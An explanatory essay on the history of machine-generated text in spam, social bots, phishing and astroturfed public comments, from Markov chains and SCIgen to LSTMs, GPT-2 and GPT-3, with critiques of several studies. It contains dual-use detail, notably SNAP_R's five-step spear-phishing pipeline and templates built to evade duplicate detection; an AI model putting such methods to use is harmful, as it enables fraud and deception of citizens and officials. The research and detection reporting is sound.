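Detection methods improved with the generators. Lavergne and colleagues noted that simple statistics expose a bare list of keywords, because it has too few common words such as "the" and "of", or sentences of odd lengths. Near-duplicate detection catches pages that spammers patch together from other sites. Markov text is harder to catch because its local word order is right. Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon (2011) later found that the usual measures detected most generated text but missed the output of Markov chains with long memories. Their method, trained on a large body of text,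 caught that output too. Baisa and Suchomel compared how often short runs of words appeared in a suspect page and in a trusted collection.

Generated text could also get past people who didn't read it. SCIgen, a program from 2005, writes fake computer science papers with a grammar, which is a set of templates whose slots can contain further templates. Its creators wanted to expose conferences that would accept anything. Labbé, Labbé and Portet report that the publishers IEEE and Springer withdrew more than 120 papers after learning that SCIgen had written them. Generated papers also made a fictitious scientist, Ike Antkare, one of the most highly cited in the world, because citation databases counted the references in these papers without checking whether the text made sense.

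Likewise, the bots that flooded political hashtags in Syria and Mexico could work even if nobody read their posts, but an operator who wants to change a voter's mind needs the voter to read what the bots write.

Spammers have since moved to newer tools. Google's current policies have a broader category, "scaled content abuse", and the first example listed is using generative AI to produce many pages of no value to users. The list still includes synonym-swapping and pages of senseless keywords.

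### An experiment with 120 Twitter bots

Freitas and colleagues tested Markov text on unsuspecting Twitter users by releasing 120 bots and monitoring them for 30 days. Half of the bots copied all their new tweets from other people. The other half copied about half of theirs and generated the rest using a Markov chain with two words of memory. All of the bots also retweeted accounts they followed about as often as they posted something new, so Markov text made up only about a quarter of the second group's output.

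The team assigned the bots to three groups of 200 real users: people chosen at random, software developers, and software developers who were connected to one another. Half of the bots had male profiles and half had female ones. Half were very active, waiting up to an hour between actions, and the rest waited up to two hours. Five bots had each combination of these features.

The generator took its sample text from the recent tweets of the users each bot was targeting. Some of the results could pass for human, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see". In others, it was obvious where phrases had been joined, as in "I'd fix health care continues to outpace much of nation's issues move to the". That tweet is about a political issue, but readers can't tell which side it supports.

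Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots. Together, the 120 bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, or about 42 per bot, and 2,128 interactions from 1,187 users, or about 18 per bot. A longer version of the study, *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network* (Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues, 2016), revised the totals to 4,601 follows and 1,991 interactions. More than 60 per cent of the interactions were retweets or "favourites", which take one click, and 7 per cent were replies to the bots' tweets. Ferrara found a similar pattern for suspected election bots.

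Surprisingly, bots that posted some Markov text gained slightly more followers than bots that only copied tweets, and drew much more interaction. Freitas and colleagues inferred that Twitter users could not tell generated tweets from human ones, possibly because so many human tweets are ungrammatical. MIT Technology Review's *How Advanced Socialbots Have Infiltrated Twitter* repeated this conclusion and suggested that someone could easily build a bot that might influence an election by spreading false rumours about a candidate.

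The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because it compares only the bots that Twitter had not suspended, and Twitter suspended Markov bots more often. This is a serious problem because the last thirty bots the team created, numbers 91 to 120, were all less active accounts that used Markov text, and a "large majority" of the 38 suspended bots had numbers between 90 and 120. A majority of 38 is at least 20, so most of the less active Markov bots must have been missing from the results. The remaining Markov bots were mainly the very active ones, while the copying bots were a more even mix. Activity affected interaction more than anything else the team varied, so the Markov group could have received more interaction even if readers did not prefer its text.

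The order in which the bots were created also makes it hard to tell why Twitter suspended the Markov bots. The team suggested that their text was poor, but also that Twitter had grown suspicious of so many new accounts by the time the last ones appeared, and both explanations fit the last thirty bots.

Freitas and colleagues did try to separate the features. For each one they calculated the share of the variation in interactions that went with changing it. The 2016 version gives these figures:

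| Target users | Activity | Posting method | Activity and method in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 41.6% | 17.3% | 37.6% |
| Software developers | 40.6% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Connected software developers | 43.2% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

The last column shows how much the effect of the posting method depended on the bot's activity level. The dependence was large among random users. In the other groups, the choice between copying and Markov text mattered little, and according to the 2016 version's summary, posting method did not significantly affect the bots' success. The figures exclude suspended bots, so some combinations must rest on very few accounts.

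Any genuine advantage may have come from the Markov tweets being closer to what the target users were discussing, rather than from the quality of the writing. The Markov text recycled the targets' own recent words, while the copied tweets came from a random sample of Twitter and only had to contain one of the 20 terms that the targets used most. Freitas and colleagues also counted interactions per bot, so the averages don't show whether users responded to the generated tweets or to the copied ones that the same bots posted. The three bots with the highest scores on Klout, a commercial measure of online influence, posted only copied tweets.

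The study measured engagement. The researchers did not ask users whether they thought the bots were people, and the bots were not designed to change anyone's opinion. Freitas and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether bots could influence people's decisions about products or candidates.

### Short posts and long emails

Markov text seemed to do worse in email. Robbie Gallagher, a security engineer, built Honey-Phish, a program that automatically answered scam emails with a link that would reveal the scammer's approximate location. He first used the script of The Big Lebowski as his sample text, and then old books, but the replies didn't sound like a potential victim. He had more success with a Reddit forum on personal finance, where people write in the first person about their money troubles.

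Hackaday's *Shmoocon 2016 phishing for the phishers* (2016) reported the early results as 41 exchanges and two clicks on the link, or 4.9 per cent. Seymour and Tully, who had built a neural network to write phishing tweets, described this in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* as two responses out of 41. They blamed the low rate on the English, which they found noticeably different from a person's.

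Two clicks are too few to support that explanation. With so few exchanges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent, a range that includes the 5 to 14 per cent Seymour and Tully give as usual for large phishing campaigns. Gallagher's later count, in *Where Do the Phishers Live?*, was 14 clicks from about 355 exchanges, close to 4 per cent. He sent no human-written emails for comparison, and his targets were professional swindlers, who had good reason to avoid strange links. Some of them wrote back personally, so at least a few of the emails were good enough to keep a scammer interested.

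Honey-Phish was involved in politics only once, by accident. Gallagher's search for scammers had put the program on the Democratic National Committee's mailing list, and it answered every email the party sent until the committee blocked it.

The contrast between Twitter and email is therefore weak evidence on its own, but there are good reasons to expect it. One is that a shorter text has fewer chances to contain an error. If half of a generator's sentences are grammatical, as Dewdney estimated for Mark V. Shaney, and errors are independent, a one-sentence post is free of errors half the time and a six-sentence email only one time in 64. Seymour and Tully made the same point about tweets, which were then limited to 140 characters, and added that Twitter users readily accepted broken English.

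Longer text also exposes faults that don't show in a single sentence. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) notes that coherent human writing keeps referring back to itself in subtle ways, which a detector can look for. A generator that chooses each word based only on the previous two cannot return to a point from its first paragraph. A single sentence has no earlier point to return to, and a reader who finds it odd may assume it belongs to a conversation they missed.

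Between September 2016 and April 2019, TorfsBot's Markov tweets averaged 1.11 likes and retweets each, and its template tweets 0.77. The templates kept the overall structure of a real tweet, while the Markov chains were better at making neighbouring words fit. Winters suggested that readers spot two words that don't belong together more easily than a flaw in a complicated structure. The bot's followers knew it was a parody, though, so the figures measure how much they enjoyed the tweets, not whether the tweets fooled them.

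The bot also replied to people who wrote to it, generating thousands of candidate tweets and choosing the one that shared the most rare words with the conversation. These replies averaged 0.23 likes and retweets, or 0.39 excluding the 1,883 replies to one user. Fewer people see a reply than an ordinary tweet, which may explain much of the gap in engagement between the two. The method could match the subject of a question but could not work out an answer.

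## Recurrent networks and sequence-to-sequence models in political and deceptive bots

By 2015 researchers had trained neural networks on millions of examples to reply to messages. In 2016 a few programmers used simpler networks of the same type to imitate politicians in public. There is no good evidence that anyone used such a network to deceive voters.

### Predicting the next character

A recurrent network takes in text one character or one word at a time. After each step it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, that summarises the text so far. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the basic equations, which amount to:

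*h*ₜ = σ(*A* *x*ₜ + *B* *h*ₜ₋₁)

*y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the current character in numerical form, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the previous step, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of weights, which stay the same at every step. *y*ₜ contains a score for each character that might come next.

The weights start out random. During training, the network predicts each character of a large sample text from the characters before it. The training program compares the prediction with the real character and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. To produce new text after training, the program picks a character according to the network's predicted probabilities, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats.

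A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the choice is. The probability of character *k* is:

P(*k*) = e^(*y*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*y*ⱼ/*T*)

If only two characters are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5, and practically always at 0.1. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) show the effect on fake restaurant reviews in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*. At a temperature of 0.1, their network kept repeating that the food was always great, while at 1 it produced "It was so delicious that I didn't spell it!!"

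### What an LSTM adds

A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden state at every step, and in training it has trouble learning connections between distant words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and adds memory cells that can hold a value for a long time. Each cell follows the rule:

*c*ₜ = *f* × *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* × *g*

The new content is *g*, while *f* and *i* are "gates" between 0 and 1 that the network sets at each step. If *f* is close to 1 and *i* is close to 0, the cell keeps its old value. In the earlier example about turtles and snails, a Markov chain with one word of memory no longer had access to "don't" when it generated the animal. An LSTM can learn to store the "don't" until then.

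Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found cells of this kind in networks they trained on War and Peace and on Linux source code. One cell switched on inside quotations, though nobody had programmed it to do this. In one case it stayed on for about 230 characters, although the error signal in training reached back only 100.

They also compared the LSTM with a refined relative of the Markov chain that predicted each character from up to 20 before it. On War and Peace, the LSTM's average error was about 10 per cent lower. Using more than seven preceding characters did not improve the other model's predictions, presumably because most longer runs of characters in a novel occur only once. The LSTM does not need the same run to have occurred before, because it stores a summary of the text rather than the text itself.

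### Replying to a message

A network that continues a text can imitate a politician's style. To answer somebody, its output also has to depend on what that person wrote. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, all at Google, solved this for translation by joining two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, processes the English sentence and ends with a fixed-length list of numbers that represents it. The second, the decoder, starts from that list and produces the French sentence word by word until it chooses a special end symbol. The same design can turn a message into a reply of any length. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

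P(reply | message) = P(*w*₁ | message) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, message) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, message)

If the decoder gives the three words of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.18. A Markov chain also multiplies word probabilities, but each one depends only on the previous word or two, whereas in a sequence-to-sequence model each one depends on the entire message and on all the words the decoder has already written.

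Training a sequence-to-sequence model took a lot of data and computing for the time. Sutskever and colleagues trained their translator on 12 million pairs of sentences, which took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

### The faults of a neural conversationalist

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) applied the sequence-to-sequence design to conversation. Vinyals and Le trained one network on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, treating each line as a reply to the one before. The subtitle network could say that a cat has no wings and that Cleopatra was "very regal". Four judges compared its answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular older chatbot. At least three of the four preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60, and the rest were ties or disagreements. The test used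 single questions, but the faults that would matter to a political operator are easier to see over several.

One fault was inconsistency. The network answered that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and that it was a doctor when asked what it did. It had learned from the lines of thousands of film characters and had no way to keep to one of them. A bot using such a network to pose as a nurse from Ohio would have had the same problem if someone asked about her work twice.

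Its answers were also short and often empty. Li, Galley and colleagues studied why in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). When they asked a similar network its name, its age and what it was doing, it rated "I don't know" the most probable reply every time and ranked answers such as "My name is John" lower.

This follows from choosing the most probable reply. Suppose that a tenth of people who are asked their name say "I don't know", and the other nine-tenths are split evenly among 30 names. Each name then has a probability of 3 per cent, so the evasive answer wins, although 90 per cent of people gave a name. Li and colleagues' remedy was to subtract points from replies that are common whatever the message:

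score = log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

A larger λ makes the penalty heavier. A variant of this method, which also checked how well each candidate reply predicted the original message, raised the number of different word pairs in replies to Twitter messages from about 11 to 27 per 100 words. It did not remove the cause of dull replies, which *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, a 2023 survey, still attributed to training that accepts only one next word as correct.

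The lack of a lasting aim is harder to fix. Vinyals and Le pointed out that people usually talk to achieve something over several turns, whereas their network was trained only to predict the next reply. When asked what it liked to talk about, it answered "nothing". The helpdesk network did sometimes guide a user to a solution, but every conversation in its training data was an attempt to solve a computer problem. To get the same result in politics, an operator would have needed many conversations in which one side patiently wins the other over, and would still have had no direct way to control whom the network's replies supported.

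### The neural political bots of 2016

The programs that produced political text with neural networks in 2016 had simpler designs, and their makers did not hide that they were bots. The best known was DeepDrumpf, a Twitter account that Bradley Hayes, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started in March. *DeepDrumpf Twitterbot Uses AI to Imitate Donald Trump* (Crowe, 2016) reports that Hayes first used just a few hours of transcripts of Trump's speeches and debates, and that he chose Trump because he expected his simple language to be the easiest to model. The network wrote one letter at a time. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Hayes worked, gave "I'm what ISIS doesn't need" as an example of its output.

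MediaPost reported that DeepDrumpf's network generated texts of 1,000 words and that Hayes tweeted the best lines. This was the reverse of a hybrid account, in which people write and software posts. When Hayes announced a mock run for president to raise money for a charity that teaches girls to program, Digital Trends reported that the account had about 27,000 followers and had sent nearly 250 tweets. Some of the accounts in the Oxford group's count sent more than that in a day. DeepDrumpf's followers knew it was a parody and saw only the funniest lines, so its popularity doesn't show how well the network's unedited text would have passed for a person's.

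In the same month, Killian Levacher of Trinity College Dublin released the "Trump Deep BS Quote Generator", which learned from politicians' tweets. Its output ranged from "Sanders is a dopey-clown" to "Bill Clinton did always thing for debate like a rock" (ADAPT Centre, *ADAPT Researcher Develops Political Twitterbot using Machine Learning*, 2016).

Trump Bot, another open imitation, generated whole speeches. A character-level LSTM completed an opening phrase, and a word-level LSTM wrote the rest. More than half of the three-word sequences in its speeches did not occur in its training transcripts. By contrast, a Markov chain that chooses each word based on the previous two can only write three-word sequences that occur in its training text.

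Even with its longer memory, Trump Bot sometimes contradicted the candidate's message. Its speeches included promises to build a wall, but also "I'm not going to win this" and "I'm not doing a great job for the vets". All of its training text came from the candidate, so one-sided data did not guarantee one-sided output. An LSTM can keep track of which side a text supports, but it learns to do so only as far as this helps it predict the next word.

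A PBS report on political bots featured both Hayes and an account that researchers suspected of being automated. BotOrNot gave the account a 70 per cent chance of being a bot. The account repeated Reddit posts that favoured Hillary Clinton and, as far as anyone could tell, didn't use a neural network or any other text generator.

### Did anyone use one covertly?

Researchers do not appear to have documented any covert political operation in 2016 or the years just after it that used a sequence-to-sequence model. As of 2017, Adams had seen no sign that influence campaigns were using recent machine learning. In *TweepFake*, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020) noted that neural networks were by then writing social media posts, but that there was "still no misuse episode".

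Neither source is based on a thorough search. Fagni and colleagues found their bots by looking for Twitter profiles and published code that mentioned text generation. The operator of a covert bot would not have mentioned it in a profile or published the code.

The lack of a known case is strong evidence of absence only if someone would probably have noticed one. Suppose you start with a 10 per cent estimate that such an operation took place. If investigators had a 50 per cent chance of exposing it, the lack of a known case should lower your estimate to about 5 per cent. If they had a 10 per cent chance, your estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent. Conditions in 2016 were probably closer to the second case, because bot detectors were not built to tell what kind of program had written a text, and a vague or clumsy reply looks much the same whether it comes from a neural network, a list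 of prewritten replies or a tired employee.

The stronger argument is that operators, like the Münster team, had little reason to spend resources on recurrent networks or sequence-to-sequence models. Grimme and colleagues added that the chatbots of 2017 could answer simple questions on a narrow subject but could not take part in an open discussion.

This makes a large neural operation in 2016 unlikely. A small trial is more plausible, because two people at a security company were able to use the technology.

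### Phishing with a neural network

Those two people were John Seymour and Philip Tully of ZeroFOX, whose program, SNAP_R, sent phishing tweets. Phishing means tricking people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and "spear phishing" tailors the message to the victim. The program worked in five steps:

1. It sorted Twitter users into groups and selected those who looked valuable or easy to engage, such as people with many followers or "CEO" in their profile.
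2. It read the target's recent tweets and took a frequent word, ignoring ones like "the", as the topic.
3. An LSTM wrote a short text that started from that topic. Seymour and Tully had trained it on phishing messages, Reddit posts and tweets.
4. The program put the target's username in front and a shortened link at the end. Because the tweet began with the username and the sending account followed nobody, hardly anyone but the target would see it.
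5. It posted the tweet at a random minute in the hour when the target was usually most active.

In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) describe two tests of a program that tweeted harmless links to Google's home page. In the first test, the program sent tweets to 90 users of a popular hashtag, and the researchers counted the clicks after two days. The link-shortening service reported visits to all 90 links, but these were probably not all from people, because Twitter and other sites run programs that open new links to check them.

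The researchers therefore had to guess which visitors were human. About 30 per cent of the links had a visit that came through Twitter's own website or app, and they counted these visitors as people. Another 36 per cent had a visit from a country where such checking programs were unlikely to operate, so they reported a click rate between 30 and 66 per cent. A larger test with the same kind of link would not have closed this gap, because they still would not have known who clicked.

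They compared this with rates of 5 to 14 per cent for large phishing campaigns, but the comparison is skewed in the program's favour. The program picked promising targets and timed its messages, and the highest rate in the sources they cite, Google's 13.8 per cent, is for people who went on to enter their password, which is a much bigger step than clicking. The 2016 paper also cites a rate of 45 per cent for manual spear phishing, which is in the middle of the program's range.

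In the second test, the program ran without step 5 and competed with a person for two hours. The person sent prewritten messages to a particular group of users.

| | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 819 | 129 |
| Clicks, at most | 275 | 49 |
| Clicks per target, at most | 34% | 38% |

The program got more than five times as many clicks as the human competitor because it contacted more than six times as many people. Each of its tweets was slightly less likely to get a click, but the gap of four percentage points could easily be chance, since the human contacted only 129 people. The test also included only one human, and both click counts are upper limits.

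Even the gain in volume probably did not come from the neural network. The person already had the messages ready, and a simple script like the Münster team's could have sent them to 819 people. Seymour and Tully found that Twitter's API rate limit was the main constraint on their program. They also reported that removing the scheduling cut the click rate drastically, and the upper estimate did fall from 66 per cent in the first test to 34 per cent in the second. The timing may therefore have mattered more than the wording. To find out, they would have had to send human-written or Markov text to comparable users under the same conditions, which they did not do.

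### Fake restaurant reviews

To test the text itself, Yao and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained an LSTM for three days on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp. A second program then replaced food words in the LSTM's output with ones that suited the restaurant, much as a template does, so that a review of an Italian restaurant would not praise the sushi.

The team then gave nearly 600 surveys to paid online workers. Each survey contained 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of them machine-written. The workers marked the reviews they thought were fake. At the most successful temperature, 0.7, they caught 16.2 per cent of the machine-written reviews, and only 40.6 per cent of the reviews they marked were machine-written.

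Workers who had been told to look for machine-written reviews did a good deal better than guessing, so Yao and colleagues went a little too far in calling the reviews "largely indistinguishable" from real ones. Of every 1,000 reviews, 125 were fake on average, and the workers marked about 20 of these and 30 of the real ones, or 16 per cent of the fakes and 3 per cent of the real reviews. They still missed five out of six fakes. In a second survey, workers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real, and gave the fakes 3.15 out of 5 and the genuine ones 3.28.

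Restaurant reviews are unusually easy for a neural network to generate because they are short, keep to a few subjects, and, when they give five stars, praise only one restaurant. In a political post, the network could drift from praising one candidate to praising a rival. The researchers limited their claim to short texts on a fixed subject.

Software detected the fake reviews better than people did. The team trained one network on generated reviews and another on real ones, then checked which network better predicted the characters in a new review. The detector reached an F-score of 0.98 with 120,000 examples of each kind and 0.80 with 1,000 of each. The F-score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged reviews that are actually fake, and a perfect score is 1. The method requires reviews already known to come from the attacker's network. It also worked better on longer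 reviews, so tweets would presumably have been harder to classify.

### Detecting machine-written tweets

Three years later, TweepFake tested 13 detectors of bot-written tweets. Fagni and colleagues collected 25,572 tweets, half from 23 bots and half from the 17 people the bots imitated. The bots used Markov chains, recurrent networks, mixtures of the two, and GPT-2, a larger language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team trained the detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest.

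The best detector, itself based on a language model, was right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Simple methods based only on which words a tweet contained managed around 80 per cent. Nearly all of the detectors were very good at recognising tweets by recurrent networks, but all of them did poorly on those by GPT-2. There is no separate result for Markov chains. The one account that used only Markov chains seems to have been grouped with accounts using mixed or unknown methods, which the detectors also caught easily.

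These bots were not disguised, and the detectors had been trained on similar tweets, so detection would be harder in real use. The best detector also wrongly flagged 11 per cent of human tweets. If one tweet in a hundred were machine-written, people would have written more than nine out of ten of the tweets it flagged.

The Yelp experiment (2017) and TweepFake (2020) suggest that an operator who used a recurrent network to write tweets in 2016 would have left traces in the wording. A purpose-built detector could have found them if someone had been looking and had examples to train it on. Both studies are too old to give a usable estimate of how well readers or software can recognise the output of 2026 models.

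## Machine-written comments and letters to government

A US federal agency normally has to publish a draft of a rule and let the public comment on it before adopting the rule. Anyone can file a comment online, and the agency usually publishes the comments it receives. Researchers can therefore read the messages and see what officials decided, which is rarely possible with election bots. People have sent officials text from templates, from GPT-2 and from its larger successor GPT-3, so researchers can roughly compare older generators with newer ones.

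### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster delivery. It received about 22 million comments, a record. Pew Research Center found that only 6 per cent of them were unique, and that seven texts made up 38 per cent of all submissions.

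One batch was better disguised because its sender used a template with interchangeable phrases. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* splits one of the template's sentences into eight phrases with three alternatives each. The first phrase could be "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". That gives 3⁸, or 6,561, versions of a single sentence, and two such sentences would give about 43 million. The sender filed about 1.3 million comments this way, and no text appeared more than twice. Jeff Kao, the data scientist who discovered them, told Quartz that he could probably write such a program "in an hour or so".

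### How Kao found the template

Kao published his analysis on HackerNoon (2017) that November, nearly three months after the official comment period had ended. Removing exact duplicates left him with 2.96 million texts, but this could not connect comments that differed in wording, so he compared their meanings instead. He used software that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. He then represented a comment of *n* words by the average of its word vectors:

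*v* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

Replacing word *a* with word *b* in a comment of *n* words moves the average by (*b* − *a*)/*n*. For synonyms, *b* − *a* is usually small, and in a 100-word comment it is divided by 100. Two comments from the same template therefore stay close together even after many swaps. A clustering algorithm, which groups nearby points, put the 1.3 million comments in one group, and Kao could then match up the interchangeable phrases.

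After Kao removed all duplicates and clusters, fewer than 800,000 comments remained. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found only three that clearly favoured repeal, so he estimated that about 99.7 per cent of the remaining comments supported net neutrality. Kao had once clerked for a commissioner who championed net neutrality, but he disclosed this and published data and code so others could check his work.

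His estimate covers only people who wrote their own comment, so it doesn't measure public opinion. It leaves out everyone who signed a form letter, many of whom were real people. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that open filing interfaces, which let other websites send comments directly to the agency, made it cheap for advocacy groups to collect comments from genuine supporters.

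The method also counts any comment that resembles no other as a real person's. If a language model had written the 1.3 million comments with different arguments and wording in each, and none had clustered, Kao would have been left with about 2.1 million "unique" comments. The share supporting net neutrality, which is the best available estimate of what people who wrote for themselves thought, would have fallen from 99.7 to 38 per cent.

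### Who sent the comments

Finding out whether the people named on the comments had agreed to them required asking them, because analysing the text could not show it. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes a survey by Startup Policy Lab, which contacted a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88 per cent of the supposed supporters of repeal denied having sent the comment, compared with 4 per cent of the supposed supporters of net neutrality.

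The New York Attorney General's office spent years investigating. In May 2021 it concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported for the Associated Press. The fakes came from both sides:

| Sender | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
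| A 19-year-old student in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

The survey's 4 per cent seems hard to reconcile with more than nine million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, probably because the survey could reach only real people. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the student used automated software and fake names to submit his comments, so there would have been nobody to deny writing them.

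The industry campaign used the names of real people. Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The money went through intermediaries to "lead generators", companies that collect and sell people's contact details. These companies were supposed to find people willing to sign a comment, but they made up the consent. One claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC consultation.

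The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The text had cost almost nothing, and the industry group had spent its money trying to obtain people's consent.

### Did the comments affect the decision?

The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. Nobody has shown that the comments changed a commissioner's vote. Internal documents from the industry campaign described its aim as giving the chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, which suggests that the organisers expected him to support it anyway. The law also does not require agencies to count comments for and against a proposal. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law is concerned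 with the substance of the arguments.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, later wrote in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the government had "foiled the attempt" because so many comments were identical. This is misleading. The repetition made the comments easy to detect afterwards, but the FCC had already accepted them, and outsiders did much of the work of exposing them. Vice reported that the agency acknowledged the failures of the process but refused to investigate them.

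### GPT-2 and the Idaho Medicaid waiver

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether a language model could do the same job without leaving a template behind. Idaho had asked for federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, changed details such as place names to fit Idaho, and used the comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2.

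The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant. Over four days his program submitted them on the government's website, where they made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 comments received. The site blocked his computer after 897 submissions, but the program sent the rest by another route. When the consultation closed, he told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

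He then showed a sample of the submitted comments to 108 online workers who had passed a short screening test. They correctly identified the source 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They judged 69 per cent of the machine-written comments to be human, and 67 per cent of the real ones. Some of the real comments were unconvincing as human writing, with typing errors, capital letters and, in several cases, a leftover "[Insert Comment Here]" from a form.

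Weiss discarded half of the generated comments he read, so the test measured what GPT-2 could do with a human editor. At that rate, he would have had to read about 2.7 million comments to match the 1.3 million template comments of 2017. A template needs checking only once, so templates were still the more practical way to produce comments in bulk in 2019. Weiss suggested that software could do the filtering but did not try it. He also let the model take either side, and most of its comments opposed the waiver, as most of the training comments had, but some supported it.

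Weiss also did not test whether software like Kao's would have caught the comments. It might have caught some, because two of the examples he printed open with the same 20-word sentence. A newer model can give each comment a different argument, length and tone on request, which makes the comments much harder to detect by clustering. Comments that make the same case would still be fairly similar, but so would comments from real people who agree.

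### GPT-3 letters to state legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested a larger model, GPT-3, on state legislators. They had students write letters on six issues, from the left and from the right, and gave these to GPT-3 as examples for generating more letters. A program then sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, alternating between student-written and machine-written letters. The researchers took a reply as a sign that the office had found the letter credible.

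According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the machine-written ones. GPT-3's letters thus drew about 11 per cent fewer replies, a small gap but unlikely to be chance with this many emails. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but GPT-3's were about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

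Some legislators explained what had made them suspicious. In one letter, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Other letters did not keep to one side of the argument, a much milder form of the weakness that made Markov chains useless for propaganda. These were faults of a 2020 model, and models have improved greatly since.

A reply is a weak measure of influence, because an office can send a polite answer to a letter it doesn't believe. The experiment also included no template letters, so it can't show how much GPT-3 improved on the older method. The improvement may have been slight in this setting. Varied text becomes valuable when thousands of messages go to the same inbox, but each legislator received only four or five emails, spread over several topics, and had no easy way to compare them with those in other offices. An operator could have sent one well-written human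 letter to all 7,200 legislators, and few would have seen a second copy.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. The agency usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this plan. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5 in June. A consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns.

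A Los Angeles Times story, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the vote, according to agency insiders. They may have, since two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But the board was also under pressure from nearly 40 local governments that opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue.

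It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. In Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive says the company did not use its AI tools in this campaign. The emails raised suspicion because several came from one CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. These replies show that some letters were unauthorised, but they are far too few to estimate how many.

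Takemura describes a similar case in North Carolina, where two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted through Speak4, another firm that advertises its use of AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a group fighting the region's limits on gas water heaters claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

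In August 2026 Bloomberg identified close to 12,000 suspicious comments supporting a Labor Department proposal on retirement savings. According to The New Republic, the comments lacked email addresses, locations and signatures, and some of the supposed authors were dead. None of the warning signs it lists involves writing style. The department had been warned in 2017, when the Wall Street Journal surveyed people named on comments about an earlier rule for financial advisers. InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017) reports that 20 of the 50 people who responded said they had not posted the comments.

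Weiss proposed that agencies send a code to each commenter's email address or phone and accept the comment only after the commenter enters it. This would have stopped the use of 1.4 million stolen identities in 2017 unless the sender controlled those people's inboxes, and it works equally well whether a template or a language model produced the comments. But it would end anonymous comments, and a well-funded operator could still register large numbers of addresses.

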